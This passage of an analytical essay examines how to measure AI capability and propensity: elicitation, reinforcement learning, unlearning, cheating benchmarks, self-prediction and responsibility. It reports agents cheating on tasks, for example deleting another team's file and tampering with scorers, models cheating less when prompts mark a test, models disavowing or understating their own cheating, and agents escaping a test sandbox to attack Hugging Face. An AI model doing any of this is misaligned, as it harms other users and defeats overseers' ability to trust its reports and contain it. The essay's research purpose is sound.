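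Donoway and colleagues' measure, excess description length, at least avoids counting wasted effort. Just before the model learns from each example, they record −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the right answer. A probability of 1/8 gives 3 bits. They add up these values over the first pass through the data and subtract the finished model's total for the same number of new examples. Suppose four examples give 8, 4, 3 and 1 bits and the finished model's value is 1 bit for each new one. The excess is 16 − 4 = 12 bits, which is roughly how much the model has learned from the data that helps with new examples. For random labels, the excess is about zero.

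*Bits That Count* applies this measure to arithmetic, science questions and other tasks. Revealing a capability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a similar level, and a few bits in a single example were often enough to reveal it. In controlled experiments, this pattern depended on whether the model already had relevant knowledge.

This is probably the best of the measures, but it averages over all the questions in the test, so it can understate what a model learned. Suppose training teaches a model a rule that saves 5 bits on one question in a hundred. The rule adds only about 0.05 bits per example to the excess, though it may be completely new to the model. The measure can also overstate how much of the skill a model learned, because learning the answer format produces a lot of useful information early in training that has nothing to do with the skill. The result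 still depends on the training method, so researchers have to use the same method when they compare models.

### Guessing the weights

If so little information is enough, perhaps an engineer could find a better model near the original one without any training in the usual sense. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, tried it. Their method has four steps:

1. Add small random numbers to the weights of a pretrained model.
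2. Test the altered model on some practice problems.
3. Do this thousands of times and keep the 50 variants that score best.
4. Let these 50 vote on the answer to each new problem.

On models of up to 8 billion parameters, guessing random changes mostly equalled or beat standard training methods that used the same amount of computing, although models trained by those methods usually answered each problem only once, without a vote. In the Qwen2.5 family, the share of random changes that improved a model's score rose steadily with model size, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. For a model without pretraining, guessing achieved almost nothing.

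The random numbers have nothing to do with the task, so only the choice of variants can convey information about it. There are about 2³⁶³ ways to choose 50 variants from 3,000, so the choice conveys at most 363 bits, or about 45 bytes, which seems too little to have taught a model to solve word problems.

Part of what the guessing revealed was trivial, though. Gan and Isola examined a 3-billion-parameter model whose score on GSM8K reached 86.7%. Of this, 19.0 percentage points came from problems that the original model had solved but answered in the wrong format, and another 12.3 came from problems it had got wrong. Voting may account for some of those 12.3 points, since it improves most models' scores. It raised the score of a much smaller model, trained with other researchers' methods, from 42.6% to 61.2%.

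The variants were also specialized, in that the changes that helped most with one task tended to make the model worse at others. So even if a model could do each of ten tasks after some small change to its weights, a single small change might not let it do all ten. Gan and Isola leave open whether guessing can produce dramatically new skills. Their gains levelled off with larger models and more guesses, which may mean that any more improvement would require weights much further from the original ones.

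In a smaller experiment, they trained simple networks to continue curves and then looked for variants that could continue a straight line. Random changes to an untrained network hardly affected the shape of its output. After pretraining on many types of curve, some of 1,000 random variants continued the line well. Pretraining had moved the network's weights close to those of networks that drew the line perfectly, although the network itself did not. So when a small change in weights is enough to give a model an ability, that may depend on a long period of earlier training.

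### Does reinforcement learning add anything?

Reinforcement learning has produced many of the recent gains in mathematics and programming, but researchers disagree about whether it gives a model new abilities. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared how models did on mathematics, programming and visual problems before and after this training. They gave each model *k* attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded.

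The trained models did better when each model had one attempt at a problem, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark when given tens or hundreds. On one set of mathematical problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the base model's right answers to 25 school problems that it solved less than 5% of the time, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. The pattern was the same in programming, where a guess would have had to pass every automated test. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training makes a model better at picking solutions it could already write, but also makes it lose some others. By contrast, distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's solutions, improved results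 however many attempts they allowed.

Later work partly supports them. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 school problems that a small model got right only after training. The untrained model solved all 29 within 64 attempts and was right 23.5% of the time on average, so correct solutions were not rare before training. However, longer training modestly improved reasoning.

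A simple formula explains why this type of training favours what a model can already do. Many versions of it reward good answers and penalise any departure from the original model. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, write the best compromise as:

*q*(*y*) is proportional to *p*₀(*y*) × exp(*R*(*y*)/*β*)

Here *p*₀(*y*) is the original probability of an answer *y*, *q*(*y*) is its new probability, *R*(*y*) is its reward, and *β* is the weight of the penalty. Suppose the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *β* is 0.1. The odds of a right answer then rise by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. If the model was right one time in a thousand, it will now be right about 96% of the time. If it was right one time in a trillion, it will now be right only about once in 45 million attempts. If the original probability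 was zero, it stays zero.

Language models rarely give an answer a probability of exactly zero, so Li and Liu ask which answers a model can practically reach with a limited budget of sampling, searching and training. Training that makes these answers more reliable reveals a capability, and training that brings new ones within reach creates a capability. This seems a sensible definition, but with a larger budget, training that had counted as creating a capability can count as revealing it, even though the model hasn't changed. Li and Liu recognise this, saying that which answers are within reach depends on the model, the sampling method, the way of scoring and the budget.

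Some of the replies to Yue and colleagues are less decisive than they look. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports that, after training, a model solved some problems that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts. But a model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail 256 times in a row about 77% of the time, so the original model may have been able to solve some of those problems in a thousand attempts. The paper's stronger point is that too much training on problems a model already solves makes its answers less varied, which lowers its score over many attempts even if it has also learned something new. When the researchers trained only on problems that the model had failed in all of eight attempts, the score over 256 attempts rose above the original model's.

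Experiments with artificial tasks give better evidence that reinforcement learning can create new abilities, because researchers can control what the model has seen. Suppose a model can reverse a word and can replace each letter with the next one in the alphabet, but has never combined the two. To do both with "cat", it would change the letters to get "dbu", then reverse them to get "ubd". *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) reports that earlier experiments with similar tasks showed that reinforcement learning can teach such combinations when the model has already mastered the parts. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (Cheng, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reports the same result with invented biographies. Models learned to combine remembered facts with facts in the prompt only if they had first learned to use each kind separately.

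Qu's own experiments with three small models add another condition, which is that the model must sometimes produce a complete solution during training. Some models carried out every part reliably but didn't improve, because they never produced a complete solution and so there was nothing to reward. After they were given a modest number of worked examples combining the parts, reinforcement learning brought large gains. In a run with 90,000 attempts, the total implied by Morris and colleagues' settings for GSM8K, a kind of solution with a one-in-a-million chance per attempt has only about a 9% chance of appearing at all.

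Yue and colleagues studied ordinary mathematics and programming, which pretraining covers well. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found gains when the model was given many attempts, but only on tasks that pretraining had covered thinly and that were just beyond what the model could do. Both sides may therefore be right about the models they tested. Qu argues that we can't say whether training reveals or creates an ability until we know what the base model can already do. Neither description fits well when a model has the parts of an ability but can't combine them, because training then reveals the parts and creates the way of combining them.

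### Suppressed or never learned

A model may fail a test because it never met the material in pretraining, or because it learned the material and its makers later trained it not to use that knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) compared the two cases in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens. For some, they filtered out text on areas of biology that people could misuse. For others, they left the text in and suppressed the knowledge afterwards with the best existing methods.

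Both filtering and suppression could make a model do badly on questions about the filtered topics, and filtering didn't noticeably harm unrelated abilities. But the filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of further training on text about those topics, more than ten times as much as the models with suppressed knowledge. Models that give the same wrong answers can therefore need very different amounts of training to give the right ones.

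Here, the models' histories seem to make a real difference to what each could have done. Both could have answered if their makers had decided otherwise, but the decision to filter one model's training data came much earlier than the decision to suppress the other's knowledge. Perhaps the earlier the decision that would have to change, the less the model "could have" answered.

But the date of a decision is generally a poor guide to how much it affects a model's abilities. Swapping two documents on the first day of pretraining would probably have left the finished model with the same abilities, while replacing its weights with random numbers on the last day would have left it with none. The filtering mattered because it left something out of the weights, and it would have mattered just as much if it had happened later with the same effect.

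If two different training histories produced exactly the same weights, the two models would respond identically to every prompt and to every further round of training, so what they can do, or could easily learn to do, would not depend on their histories. In practice, two histories almost never end in the same weights, and a model's history is often the best evidence of what its weights contain. That evidence is not conclusive, so an engineer has to change the model and test it to find out how far it is from answering.

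The distance looks like a matter of degree. Three hundred million tokens is a lot of text, but only about one part in 1,800 of these models' pretraining data. There are also many intermediate cases, since a filter may miss a few documents, or a model may have learned enough general biology to infer part of what is missing. The line is sharper for the poets' birth years, because either the weights contain a year or the new data has to supply it. A skill such as addition has no such line, since a model may have some of the parts, or all of them without the tendency to combine them.

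### Reports that a model "cannot"

Developers and governments want to know whether a model can do something dangerous, and a report may conclude that it can't. A tester can show that a model can do something within some limit on changes to it by finding one change that works, but to show that it can't, she must rule out every change within the limit, and there are usually far too many to try. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, point out that people have often drawn new capabilities out of existing models, sometimes long after their release. They evaluate testers' methods on models with a hidden capability that a password reveals. If a tester's methods miss a capability that she knows is there, her failure to find one in another model is weak evidence that the other model lacks it.

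The claim "the model cannot do X" is therefore incomplete until the report states which changes the testers allowed, both to how people use the model, such as its prompts and tools, and to its weights. If the testers trained the model, the report should give the training method, the amount of training and the data, since all of these affected the results above. It should also give the number of attempts. If a model fails all 256 attempts at a task, we can be 95% confident only that its success rate is below about 1.2%.

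The changes a report considers should depend on who could make them. If a company keeps the weights private and doesn't offer fine-tuning, a report on what its customers can do with the model can treat the weights as fixed. Once the company publishes the weights, anyone with enough computing power can train the model further, and the report must state how much training the testers tried. Even the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could use the missing information when it was in the prompt, where a search tool might put it. Whether these models can answer questions about the filtered topics may therefore depend on whether they can look things up.

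## What a system would choose

A model that can do something dangerous would not necessarily do it. If the starting condition *s* is fully specified, a deterministic program *P* would give exactly one result, *P*(*s*). But people rarely specify the situation fully. A company that asks whether a coding agent (a language model that carries out tasks by running commands) would cheat at its work hasn't specified how its staff will word the tasks, which files will be on the machine or what the seed will be. Each way of filling in these details has a definite answer, and the answers may differ.

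The useful answer is then a rate: the system's propensity to do X, meaning how often it does X across a stated range of situations. To calculate it for *P*, we weight each starting condition in the range by how common it is, with the weights adding up to 1. We then add up the weights of the starting conditions from which *P* gives X.

Suppose a chess program castles with 900 of 1,000 random seeds in one position and with 30 of 1,000 in another. If the two positions are equally common, its propensity to castle is 46.5%. If the first comes up nine times out of ten, the propensity is 81.3%, although the program is the same. A propensity is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which situations it covers and how common each one is.

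Capability and propensity also call for different tests. To find out what a model would do, a tester has to sample conditions in the proportions in which they occur, rather than pick those in which the model does best, and she has to count refusals as results.

### How often agents cheat

In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan began publishing how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one test in which an agent had to free up space in file storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. Tampering with the program that scores the task also counts as cheating.

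The rate in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to Faisal, the scenarios belong to 11 environments, and the testers repeat each variant five times. These are some of the results for the 20 models, from Gray Swan and Faisal:

| Model | Rate of cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
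| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Differences in ability probably don't explain this spread. Any of these agents can delete a file with a single command, and GPT-6.2 Astra is one of the strongest models available. Its rate is also above zero, so it cheated at least once.

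The average doesn't show how the cheating is distributed across scenarios. A model that cheats in every run of one scenario and never in the other 24 has a rate of 4%, and so does a model that cheats in 4% of the runs of every scenario. A company could keep the first model away from one kind of task, but that wouldn't work for the second.

Task difficulty also affects how often models cheat. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, models that almost never cheated on standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions, perhaps because their training prevents cheating only when they can find an honest solution. A very capable model may therefore have a low cheating rate partly because it finds the tasks easy.

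The same models cheated at quite different rates in other tests. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs on a benchmark still in development, and Claude Opus 5.5 in about 30%. Gray Swan measured 4.1% for both. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the two Opus 5.5 figures, since Gray Swan's confidence interval for that model is 1.2% to 7.8%. The two benchmarks use different situations and may also define cheating differently.

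Adding one sentence to a prompt can greatly change how often a model cheats. In an environment with an obvious opportunity to cheat, Fable 5.2 cheated 34% of the time. When peralice added a line at the start of the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the rate hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment on one environment, and peralice calls it tentative. But if a model cheats less when the prompt identifies a test, then tests it can recognise will understate how often it cheats in real use.

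Telling models not to cheat also reduces cheating, though not reliably. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three different prompts. The propensity to cheat was 33.0% with no instruction about cheating and 8.5% with the strictest prompt, which listed forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Four models cheated more when told not to. The 1,518 runs amount to one per combination of model, task and prompt, so some of those increases may be due to chance.

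UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, counts it as cheating when a model goes outside the scope of a task or does something the rules explicitly forbid. It uses another language model to search the records of each run, and treats its results as lower bounds because this monitor may miss some cases. In its cybersecurity tests, according to the Chinese news report *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), GPT-5.4 attempted to cheat in 67 of 475 runs, or 14.1%, and Claude Mythos Preview had the lowest rate of the five models, at 7.8%. These figures can't be ranked alongside Gray Swan's because the tasks and the definition of cheating are different.

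### If the cheese had been on the left

A rate also doesn't show why a system does what it does. A system that cheats in 30% of runs may do so because cheating gets the task marked as complete. Or it may be repeating a pattern from its training, and would cheat just as often if cheating achieved nothing. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes using this difference to define agency: a system is an agent if it would have come to follow a different policy, or rule for picking actions, had its actions had other effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

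Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It sets off left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The chance of getting the cheese is:

- setting off right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70
- setting off left: 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30

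So the mouse goes right. If the cheese were on the left nine times out of ten, the two chances would swap, and a mouse that had learned of the change would go left, so the mouse is an agent by the definition. Kenton and colleagues include the condition about learning because no animal or program can adapt to a change that doesn't affect anything it observes.

A trained program could take the mouse's place. During training, a second program tries each direction 1,000 times, counts how often it finds the cheese, and writes the better direction into a file. It finds the cheese about 700 times on the right and 300 times on the left, so it writes "right" and stops. The finished program only reads the file. If someone then moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, the finished program still goes right and finds the cheese only 30% of the time. "It would have gone left if the cheese had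 usually been on the left" is true only if it means that the cheese had usually been on the left during training. On this changed-history reading, the sentence describes a different past, in which training would have written "left" in the file.

A planning program can do the same job without training. It takes the two probabilities as input, works out the chance of getting the cheese in each direction, and picks the better direction. With 0.75 and 0.9 it goes right. Changing the 0.9 to 0.1 makes it calculate 0.30 for right and 0.70 for left, so it goes left. Only that number in the starting condition has changed, while the program's text and history are the same.

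This works only for the facts that the planner reads. Suppose its programmer wrote the 0.75 into the code because the ice never seemed to change. If the ice got worse and the mouse slipped three times out of four, the planner would still calculate a 0.70 chance for right, though the real chance would be 0.30. It would have gone left only if its programmer had written a different number, so this is again a claim about a different past.

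Kenton and colleagues apply the distinction to thermostats. If someone altered a heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still turn the heater on when the room was cold, so the thermostat alone isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about such a heater, so the thermostat and the process that created it together count as an agent. Similarly, they count the process of reinforcement learning as an agent but generally not the policy it produces, because the policy stays fixed after training.

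If the test includes the process that created a system, very many systems count as agents. LLVM and its developers together pass, because the rule about powers of two presumably depended on how fast multiplication was, but the developers were clearly agents already. Kenton and colleagues see this as an insight, because simple systems often get most of their goal-directedness from whatever made them. That seems right, but it means we can't say whether a system is an agent without specifying whether its makers are included. The result also depends on which variables are in the researcher's model. If the model omits the outcome a system is really pursuing, their procedure will instead identify one of that outcome's causes as the goal.

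Still, the test can settle practical questions. A system that recommends videos may push its users towards extreme opinions. One proposed safeguard is to reward it for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of for actual clicks. But if engineers built that model from records of past clicks, it reflects how people's opinions responded to what they saw. If people had responded differently, the predictions and the recommendations would have been different too. Kenton and colleagues conclude that such a system may be influencing opinions in a goal-directed way, despite the safeguard.

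Language models have features of both cheese-finding programs. Their weights stay fixed after training, like the file, but a prompt can describe what an action will lead to, as the planner's input does. For example, the strictest prompt in Kouremetis's experiment included a warning that cheating would mean failure. The drop in cheating might show that the models adapt to the effects of their actions. But the prompt also listed what was forbidden, and a model might respond to the list alone. To separate these explanations, a tester could keep the list and vary only the stated consequence.

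### Asking the model

Asking a model what it would do takes far less work than running thousands of tests, but its answers can be badly wrong. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, gives an example in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). Some models disavowed cheating strategies when asked about them but still cheated on their tasks.

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) studied this with questions that are easy to check. They asked a model to suppose that it had received a prompt, such as an unfinished sentence, and to give the second character of the answer it would have written. The model had to reply without writing out any reasoning. In a separate conversation, they gave it the actual prompt at temperature 0 and compared the results. Before fine-tuning, models were about as accurate as always guessing the most common answer. After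 fine-tuning on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, GPT-4o's accuracy on new types of prompt rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

To test whether an outside observer could learn as much from the same examples, Binder and colleagues trained a second model on the first one's behaviour. Llama 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o also predicted itself better than Llama predicted it, by 49.4% to 36.6%, so Llama's advantage didn't come from being the better predictor. More examples didn't close the gap.

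They then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no hypothetical questions. Where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. This is hard to explain if the model had only memorised facts about itself, since those facts would now be out of date.

Binder and colleagues suggest that a model works out internally what it would write and then reads off the second character. This would explain why models couldn't predict the main character of a story they would write, or the length of an answer. Writing a story takes a round of computation for every token, and the model has far fewer rounds in which to answer a question about it. Models also had no advantage in predicting whether they would change an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama was right about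 itself 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5% of the time.

Later research is divided on whether models predict themselves better than other models predict them. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that they do, and attributes this to a model's access to the abstractions it has learned. It denies that these experiments show any awareness of how the model processes information. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found no advantage. Two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, were each trained to judge claims about their own behaviour under changed conditions. Both improved considerably, but neither judged these claims better than the other model did after training on the same claims. The paper notes that Li and colleagues (2026) did find an advantage in a related test, in which the prompts contained hints.

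The least encouraging results concern the behaviour people most want to know about, such as giving in to pushback, misusing a tool or lying under pressure. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models how often they would do such things and compared the answers with measured rates in nine evaluations. The correlation was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. Showing the models the exact test questions raised it to 0.24. But asking the same models about "capable AI agents in general" gave 0.28, and other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour at least as well as its own answers did. The largest models were not clearly better at predicting their own behaviour. They also described themselves too favourably, reporting less harmful behaviour than they attributed to a generic agent.

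These findings conflict less than they seem to. Binder and colleagues found that models had an advantage in predicting their own single words and short answers, but not their longer outputs or whether they would give in to pushback. A model may have some special access to the next few tokens it would write but none to its propensities. Training doesn't obviously fix this, because Blandfort and Pawar found that fine-tuning a model on a record of its own behaviour also changed the behaviour it was supposed to predict. For now, anyone who wants to know how often a model would cheat has to observe what it does.

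### "It could not have done otherwise"

In July 2026, Faisal reports, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test escaped from their closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One might argue that the agents themselves bear no responsibility for this:

1. A system is responsible for an action only if it could have done otherwise.
2. A deterministic program could not have done otherwise.
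3. So a deterministic program is not responsible for anything it does.

Premise (2) is true of every deterministic program if "could" means "could with everything held fixed", including the seed and the other requests on the server. But if human choices are also determined, the premise is true of every person on the same reading, so the argument can't excuse machines without excusing people too. And if radioactive decay is truly random, the argument wouldn't apply to a program that got its seed from a Geiger counter, which seems a poor reason to blame that program.

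Other readings give less support. On the small-change reading, an agent that attacks with some seeds and not with others could have done otherwise, so (2) is false of it. (2) is still true of a program that attacks from every nearby starting point. If an agent compared attacking with staying inside its environment, and the comparison determined what it did, staying was one of its options. List's coarser description may also leave several actions open. On the changed-history reading, (2) is false of almost any program, but mainly because its makers could have trained it differently.

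The argument therefore needs the strict reading in (2), and it must use the same reading in (1), or "could" changes meaning halfway through. An incompatibilist may accept (1) on that reading, but Dennett and Fischer, who think people can be responsible in a deterministic world, would reject it.

Even on weaker readings, (1) is open to doubt. Suppose an engineer adds a monitor that will force a chess program to move its knight if it is about to play anything else. The program picks the knight move anyway, so the monitor does nothing. No seed would have led to a different move, yet the program's own comparison of moves still explains the one it made. In 1969 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued from cases like this that a person can be responsible for something she couldn't have avoided.

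The conclusion follows only if one accepts a premise that would also excuse people in a deterministic world. It may still be true if responsibility requires moral thought, as List holds, or consciousness. A compiler has neither, even if it could have produced a different output. Determinism doesn't settle whether a language model has either.

It also would not follow that nobody is responsible for the attack. Moore points out that punishment can discourage only what depends on a choice. A fine doesn't change weights that stay fixed after training, just as moving the cheese doesn't change the word in the file. But a company that expects to pay the fine may choose to train its next model differently.
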